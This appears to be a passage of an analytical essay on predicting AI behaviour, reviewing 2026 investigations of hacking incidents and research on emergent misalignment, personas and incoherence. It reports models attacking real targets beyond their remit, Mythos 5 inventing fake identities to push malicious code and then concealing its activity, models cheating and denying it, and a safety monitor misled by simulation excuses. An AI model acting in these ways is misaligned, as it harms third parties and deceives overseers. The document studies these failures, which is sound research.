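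All of these answers are still the model's own words, which may be unreliable for other reasons too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that government testers caught five models cheating on hacking tasks and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

Resampling avoids this problem by measuring what a model does. The researchers take the record up to a chosen point, edit one piece of evidence and let the model continue many times. They then compare how often it takes the action with how often it does so from the unedited record. If a belief caused the action, evidence against that belief should make the action less frequent.

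The researchers added evidence of a real internet at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. This raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations with or without this evidence. In one of these, it wrote that the registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

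This result weakens the July explanation most, though it leaves some role for belief. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing. It behaved as if any remaining chance of a simulation were permission to attack. Most people would do the opposite and hold back as long as there was a fair chance that the victim was real.

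Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's internal state differed from its words, using a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool produced a description of something real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

### Models whose words were a better guide

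Opus 4.7 shows why it would be a mistake to ignore stated reasons altogether. It recognised that its target was a real company but wrote that the company must be part of the exercise. When researchers questioned it at various points in the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. If those answers reflected what was driving it, further proof that the company was real should have made no difference, while a sign that it lacked permission should have stopped it. The researchers added different pieces of evidence to the record and counted how often it still acted against the company's site:

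| Addition to the record | Took any action | Tried to scan, alter or break into the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Both predictions held, but Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Its stated reason was therefore a good guide to what would stop it, but did not reliably show whether it had checked for permission.

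The hopeful part of the July post was that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint in the original run seems to have been largely luck. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

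However, what this model wrote about its situation did seem to affect what it did. It stopped in every replay when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. They also gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. When it discovered that its intended target had gone offline, it used the command within four turns every time. In the original run, without that command, it had looked for other targets.

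In the September assessment, stated beliefs therefore related to actions differently in each of the three models. Mythos 5 went ahead whether or not it wrote that the target might be real. Opus 4.7 went ahead while calling the target real, and held back when something denied it permission. The internal model's behaviour depended on whether it had concluded that the target was real, and it was biased towards the convenient conclusion. A single human explanation, that the models thought it was a game, had been applied to all three.

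### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, its staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

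AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so nobody could blame an accidental connection. It was also more careful than Anthropic had been five days earlier, saying it could not yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario and describing its early analysis as mixed.

The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had both allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. But AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this severity. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. An employer might reasonably not give a professional security tester that instruction either.

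Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran follow-up tests on the incident for AISI. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words, such as "persona" for a real person, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Some copies of the model continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the outside world. The researchers asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

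After about four clarifications of the facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a direct order under the heading "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in three of 25 replays.

The expectation that a model will avoid what it calls harmful fails badly for Mythos 5 and to some degree for others. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

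These models answered the question in one run and attacked in another, so they may not be hypocrites who know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may never have considered the question. A person who has just agreed that something would hurt a stranger still has that in mind when he acts next, but a model can give the right answer in one run and never consider the matter in another. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

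Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The models' stated reasons may be useful for forecasting. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles. Järviniemi's team infers that models which cite obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier. Nobody seems to have checked this yet, though it would be simple to do.

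Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In July, by contrast, the company had stressed that its models were mistaken about where they were.

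The two organisations interpret the better behaviour of newer Claude models differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may behave better because their training improved, or because they are better at noticing when someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs in the 100 challenges, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. Both organisations have arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review their incidents.

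### Whether the new explanation does better

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it is willing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues use the term "motivated reasoning". These terms also come from descriptions of people, so the new explanation could repeat the old mistake. To be justified, it has to predict things that an explanation based on a simple false belief would not.

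If a model's reasoning is biased, it should read the same evidence differently once it has committed to a plan, as the paused records of Mythos 5 suggest it does. Its errors should also mostly favour the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that he was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that someone had planted the project, although many real programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

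The list's one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. Since the maintainer was a real person, bad arguments were always more likely to point toward the maintainer being simulated. A fairer test would include simulated targets and check whether models make bad arguments that a target is real when that conclusion helps them finish the task.

If a model is reckless, it will carry on after admitting a risk, even outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70%, so the trait is not unique to Mythos 5.

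Anthropic also recreated the hacking incidents in simulation, where an automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. This fits both the July explanation and biased reasoning, since a model could attack because it has concluded that the target is fake, or reach that conclusion because it is already set on attacking. The result is even harder to interpret because the whole environment was a simulation, so the models were right this time.

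Neither explanation predicts how quickly an instruction loses its effect. The researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's record that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. A reckless employee might ignore an instruction from the start, but he would not usually obey it at first and stop three steps later. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

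Momentum might also explain an apparent conflict between the two investigations. A single line saying that the system was real stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, while 16 clarifications had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic put its line immediately before the model's next step, when the model had not yet committed to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues put the AISI clarifications in a long summary, when the model was about to submit the code. No experiment has varied the timing and the wording separately, so this explanation is a guess.

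Comparing a model with a person also leaves out the model's training. A human security tester has spent nearly all his life outside exercises, so he has good reason to assume that a stranger online is real. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were.

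Anthropic found no definite root cause. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which counts against the idea that training simply rewarded it. But the company did find that leaving out a set of training tasks made a difference. These tasks teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and Anthropic had dropped them partly because it feared they made the model lazy. When researchers trained a version of Mythos 5 with more such tasks, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a similar model would probably learn more from knowing that these tasks were dropped than from deciding whether the model is reckless by character.

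### The risk of reading in too much

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, had warned about this kind of language a year before the incidents. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research into scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Anecdotes impressed researchers at the time, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had largely been copying his teachers.

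Summerfield and colleagues argue that ape-language research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and lacked a strong theory, and that research into AI scheming risks making the same mistakes. They want researchers to state hypotheses in advance, use control conditions and avoid describing models in terms of beliefs and desires when the evidence doesn't support it.

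People usually raise this warning against sinister readings of a model's behaviour, but Anthropic's July explanation shows that a charitable reading can go wrong in the same way. Someone who says a model made an honest mistake attributes a humanlike belief to it, just as someone who says it plotted does.

The later investigations meet part of the standard by comparing edited records with unedited ones, repeating each condition many times and testing several models. But most of Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 start from a single run, so the replays carry over whatever the model had already done, and both teams used AI models to classify most of the results. Anthropic's researchers also say they trust their resampling results less than the chain of thought and the answers to questions, because they have less experience interpreting resampling. That preference is odd after September, although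 they are right that a badly edited record can make a model behave unnaturally.

One objection to Summerfield and colleagues is that the victims of an attack do not care whether the attacker has beliefs. The maintainer had to deal with malicious code and invented colleagues either way. This is a good reason to act on the behaviour before its cause is settled, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. But the cause matters for prevention. Someone who accepted the July explanation would mainly have fixed the network settings and made the tests' briefings accurate. Anthropic did tighten its test environments, but it has also changed its training and added tests for biased reasoning. Its earlier tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence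 about whether it was real, an omission relevant to how developers list risks.

Automated monitors can also accept a model's reasons too readily. Anthropic uses a Claude model to flag serious misconduct in the work of AI agents. When researchers gave it the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning about a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When they removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack, and would probably have missed it if that model had not written that it was doing harm.

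## How far models trained on human text behave like people

Investigators called Mythos 5 reckless, but the word described only some of its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether to expect such words to describe an AI system at all. Some hold that human experience is no guide, because a mind need not resemble ours. Others hold that a language model learns human characters from its training text, so someone who understands people can predict much of what it will do.

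### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 book chapter that human experience is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave. He wrote that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share a basic design. An AI system need not share it. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* pictures all possible minds as a map. Humans occupy a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much, and possible AI systems are spread across the rest. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers such a wide range of minds.

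Mark Bailey, who chairs a department at the US National Intelligence University, put the argument to American intelligence agencies in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization* (2023). He writes that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot vanishes when one considers all possible minds. He prefers to think of AI systems as optimisers, a broader class that includes anything that drives toward particular outcomes, such as natural selection. He argues that we can guess how either person would behave but can't do the same for AI. He also argues that we can't explain an AI system's decision by its motive, as a jury might explain why a driver swerved, because a neural network has learned parameters but no intent.

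This argument shows that an AI system could be very unlike us, but not that any particular one is, because developers don't pick at random from all possible minds. Nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, but we don't expect gibberish in tomorrow's newspaper, because people choose what to print. Training also selects, and the first stage of a language model's training selects for predicting what people write. We therefore can't infer how much such a model resembles us from the range of possible minds alone.

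Bailey moves from the first claim to the second when he places AI minds outside the set of human minds, although nothing in his argument rules out an overlap. One of his examples even suggests an overlap. In a controlled test of whether GPT-3 was fit for medical use, a chatbot based on the model encouraged a patient to commit suicide. No doctor should say that, but people do say such things to each other online, and GPT-3 learned largely from internet text. Yudkowsky claimed less than Bailey. He warned against deducing what AIs in general will want, and thought the real task was to create one particular system whose good effects someone could justify.

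Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI safety researchers have themselves been anthropomorphic in assuming that any sufficiently capable system will be a single agent that acts in the world and struggles to survive. Animals are like that because their ancestors had to keep one body alive long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, and developers could organise their abilities differently. He also points out that even the "rational agent" of economics and AI theory began as an idealised human.

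The usual reply is that an AI system could try to preserve itself without having evolved, since being switched off would hinder almost any goal it pursued. The reply holds only if the system pursues goals over time, which is part of what Drexler questions.

The evidence so far is hard to interpret. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in this field, discusses an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The original researchers saw this as self-preservation. Later investigators traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. A language model might also resist shutdown because it has learned from many stories whose characters fight to stay alive.

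### Characters learned from text

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, since a model that can continue any text can write the lines of many characters. They could then say that a chatbot lied, meaning that its character lied, without attributing to the underlying model human traits it lacks.

"Role play with large language models" argues that a model does not have to settle on one character, and uses the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot may not. If someone reruns the chatbot's final answer, it can name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

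*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), turned the idea into an account that can be used to predict how training changes a model. In their account, a model learns during its first stage of training to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which refines the Assistant persona. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular answer, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer in that situation, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

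For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. A person who used those names probably lived around that time. The account also applies to some odd self-descriptions. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock goal of AI systems in takeover stories. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

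However, the Assistant is a strange character. *LLMs roleplay characters* criticizes most developers for deciding how it should behave, such as being cheerful and never embarrassing the company, without working out what kind of person acts like that. Marks and colleagues add that some traits developers may want, such as comfort with having no lasting memory or the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, rarely appear in fiction. Human experience is presumably the least useful guide to these traits.

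One bold prediction is that dangerous behaviour will come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives. If so, a developer who thinks carefully about people should be able to imagine most of what could go wrong.

But Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete the account is. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where every goal belongs to the character, to a model that has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. One of their results doesn't fit the purest version of the simulator view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's unfinished message, which said that a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before the Assistant training,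 the model typically gave each side about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice.

Marks and colleagues point out that game-playing networks have learned to pursue goals by trial and error, without any human examples. Developers are now doing much more trial-and-error training on language models, which could make the models less like characters from human text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account of models as characters becoming less accurate during 2025, but they describe this as an intuition.

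A bigger problem is that very little could count against the account if humanlike behaviour supports it and unhumanlike behaviour is treated as a malfunction. Marks and colleagues attribute a model's error in ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to limited ability. When a string of gibberish gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, they call it something like a bug in the simulation. Both explanations are plausible, but a fairer test is whether anyone could have used the human template to predict a surprising result before seeing it.

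### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise came in February 2025 from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to write that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

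The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

The controls are the most informative part. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. In another version, the researchers kept the same insecure answers but changed the apparent reason for writing them, by having the user ask for insecure code for educational purposes. That model showed no misalignment either.

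Ordinary mirror-imaging gets this result wrong. If a company taught a decent programmer bad habits without telling him, he would write bad code but otherwise stay the same, and nobody would expect him to start admiring Hitler. Under the persona account, the question is what sort of person would have written these answers, rather than what a person would become after this training. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program without telling them may well be malicious, while someone who does it for a class is just being helpful.

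There is some direct evidence that a misaligned model draws on characters it had already learned. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for a podcast, says that in OpenAI's replication a model wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

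### Whether anyone predicted it

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising various experimental outcomes would be. According to The Decoder, these researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

The survey proved useful almost immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* describes people on Twitter responding that everyone had expected the result. One of them argued that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would obviously do so in others. Evans answered by citing the survey. He later told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

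Evans called it a "little survey", and rating a list of outcomes for surprise is easier than forecasting one unprompted. The survey is still much better evidence than people's memories of what they used to think. It shows that the researchers who took part did not expect the result. The result may still have been predictable, since the idea that models simulate characters had been in print since at least 2022. Apparently nobody had worked out what that idea implied for a model trained on insecure code, so the persona account explained emergent misalignment only afterwards.

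Later evidence gives somewhat more support to the idea that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. If the idea is right, more text about misaligned AI should produce more misaligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding such text to the first stage of training. The resulting models chose the misaligned action on a set of related questions 51% of the time, up from 45%. The change was in the predicted direction but not large.

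A harder test is to predict the side effects of training from the data alone. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions. Each asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase one bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception. Forecasters are scored on how well they rank the cases, and guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance.

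Chen and colleagues then had an AI auditor read the dataset and score how coherently it pushed towards each bad behaviour. They used the highest of these scores to estimate how far misbehaviour would spread, on the theory that a bad persona matters more than a match in topic. A simple statistical model combined this estimate with three other signals and scored 0.80 on models and datasets not used to fit it. Its predictions depended almost entirely on the auditor's highest score.

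So an idea from the persona account helped to make real forecasts. But the same signal might work if bad data damaged a model's good behaviour in a way unrelated to characters. The forecast outcomes were also answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in an open conversation.

### Evidence against a change of character

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as narrow training eroding a model's earlier safety training, which doesn't require the model to adopt a villainous persona. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but peculiar data. It gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and in 4.5% after training on toilet humour. This fits the erosion explanation, since it's hard to see why someone with odd taste in music would be malicious.

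Those figures are not directly comparable with the 5.9% for insecure code, because the models and scoring were different. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers using different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

But weakened safety training can't easily explain the control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. If writing insecure code weakens safety training, it should do so whatever the user says the code is for. According to The Decoder, the misaligned model also refused harmful requests much more often than a model whose refusals had been deliberately trained away. Both processes may contribute, with odd data causing a little misalignment and data that implies a malicious author causing more.

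Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona account more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before the extra training to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After the training, the model tended to give more evil answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference.

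They also rewrote datasets without changing the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into Python functions that returned the same advice. Changing advice to code, or in one case code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Bad advice implies much the same author in either format, so a theory about authors would not predict such a large drop.

The headline correlation is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues report the best result from any layer of each model, although they found the pattern across many layers. Their results rule out a complete change of character but seem compatible with a partial one. Evans had already told Quanta that the misaligned models were "not coherent" and gave a nice answer one time and a malicious one the next. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave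 in markedly different ways. Someone who expects a misaligned model to act like a villain would look for the same bad behavior everywhere and would miss a model that is dangerous only on prompts resembling its training data.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal, although the lists never mentioned it.

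Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number lists for each trait. Before training, their student model, a small version of Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues had trained the student with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model instead. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation, which in training had included a line identifying the model as Qwen. When the researchers removed that line at test time, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. For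 two other animals, cats and eagles, they recovered most of the effect by switching on the add-on only at the word "Qwen".

Nobody could have predicted this by thinking about people. A person who copies out a friend's random numbers doesn't start to share the friend's love of an animal, and wouldn't lose it again when someone stopped mentioning his name. The persona account would not have helped either, because it relies on working out what sort of author would write a given text, and no reader could tell from a list of three-digit numbers that its author loves wolves. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that the signal depends on how a particular network stores information, not on what the numbers mean.

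How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Nief and colleagues consider the effect an unstable way to pass on behaviour, but Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. Still, the effect means that reading training data as a person would is not enough to check it.

In a contrasting experiment, according to Qureshi, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, and it began to identify as Adolf Hitler. Each fact would have passed a careful safety check, and the dataset would look as innocent to a reviewer as the earlier one. But someone who knew enough about Hitler could have recognised him from the whole list, so the persona account easily explains this case.

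### Failures that serve no goal

Yudkowsky's argument and the persona account both lead people to look for something stable behind a model's behaviour, whether an alien goal or a human character. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how stable the behaviour is. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that outputs 110 every time has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 100. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first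 model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use an equivalent split for probabilities.

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make errors of the first kind. Errors of the second kind look more like accidents.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, and that alone could explain the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

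Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less so, though that trend was noisy.

These results count against the expectation that a capable AI system will be a single-minded optimiser, as Bailey's definition suggests. Hägele and colleagues argue, and Drexler would presumably agree, that making a system like a language model act as an optimiser at all is very hard, and that developers should not expect it to happen without considerable effort.

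Inconsistent responses about being switched off are also hard to explain on the persona account. If the Assistant has settled preferences about being switched off, it should express roughly the same ones each time. Shanahan's version fits the inconsistency better because it doesn't assume the model commits to one character, but it predicts only a range of behaviour, not any particular act.

Here the comparison with people came before the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He had asked one group of people to rank various humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group rated the entities that the first group thought more intelligent as less coherent. The later experiments supported the idea that capable systems can fail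 incoherently, but larger models were more incoherent only in some settings. Reasoning from human inconsistency was therefore a modest success in anticipating how AI systems behave.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes, both consistent and inconsistent. Incoherent failures can still be dangerous, since a single harmful act can be enough. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the models had been trained toward the wrong target. They expect consistent errors to dominate when models are trained that way. Mythos 5's repeated attacks in AISI's replays are an example of a consistent failure. The paper tested models from 2025, and developers have since changed much about how they train models to act over long periods.

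### Denying humanlike traits that are there

People who distrust anthropomorphism can overcorrect. The primatologist Frans de Waal called it "anthropodenial" when scientists refused in advance to see humanlike traits that animals really had. The equivalent for AI is to insist that a language model only matches patterns, so words like "malicious" or "panicked" can never help us understand it.

That view would also have failed to predict emergent misalignment. If a model were a store of code patterns, the same insecure code should have the same effect whatever the user's stated purpose. The effects differed greatly, and the easiest way to understand why is to consider what the purpose implies about a person.

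In another example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as though it was panicking while playing Pokémon, and according to Marks and colleagues, this seemed to go with worse reasoning and decisions. Whether or not Gemini felt anything, a developer who dismissed this language would have missed a sign that the model was about to play badly.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about the dangers of treating AI as human, but it recommends judging each human-like capacity separately rather than denying them all. It also recommends keeping a system's performance separate from claims about what underlies it. A system can pursue a goal, in the sense that it keeps working towards an outcome, without having feelings about it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

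Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant as one would about a person. They suggest generally treating it as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a model that has learned how people react to mistreatment might simulate an Assistant that resents being mistreated. This extends the persona account to a case nobody has properly tested. Someone could train two otherwise identical models, one on text in which people treat an AI assistant badly and one on text in which they treat it well, and see whether the first sabotages its work more often.

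## Expecting a new model to behave like earlier ones

People who work with AI systems usually base their expectations of a new model on the previous one rather than on human beings. This is sensible because developers normally build successive models with similar designs and overlapping training data. By the time a new model arrives, millions of people may also have used its predecessor in ways that no test team would have thought of. Whereas Kent's analysts had a handful of earlier Soviet crises to go on, a developer has far more evidence about its last model than about anything else that resembles the new one.

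As with any analogy, inferring a new model's behavior from an earlier one's is sound only if the two are alike in whatever causes the hazardous behavior. Two models can write in the same style and share most of their training, yet differ in the factor that determines whether they will break out of a test environment, and usually nobody knows what that factor is.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

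Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model never does some harmful thing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. The true rate may be zero, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 300 failures in a million uses, which a popular model reaches quickly. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

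The bound applies only to the model the developer tested, under the test conditions. It carries over to a successor only if the two models are alike in the relevant respects, and doubt about that can easily matter more than the bound itself. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the new model is alike in those respects, and thinks that if it isn't, it will fail in 10% of uses. That 1% chance alone adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to the expected failure rate, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

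More tests of the old model would reduce the 300 but not the 1,000. The 1% and the 10% are invented, but a forecaster would have to be very sure that the new model resembles the old one for the 1,000 to become negligible.

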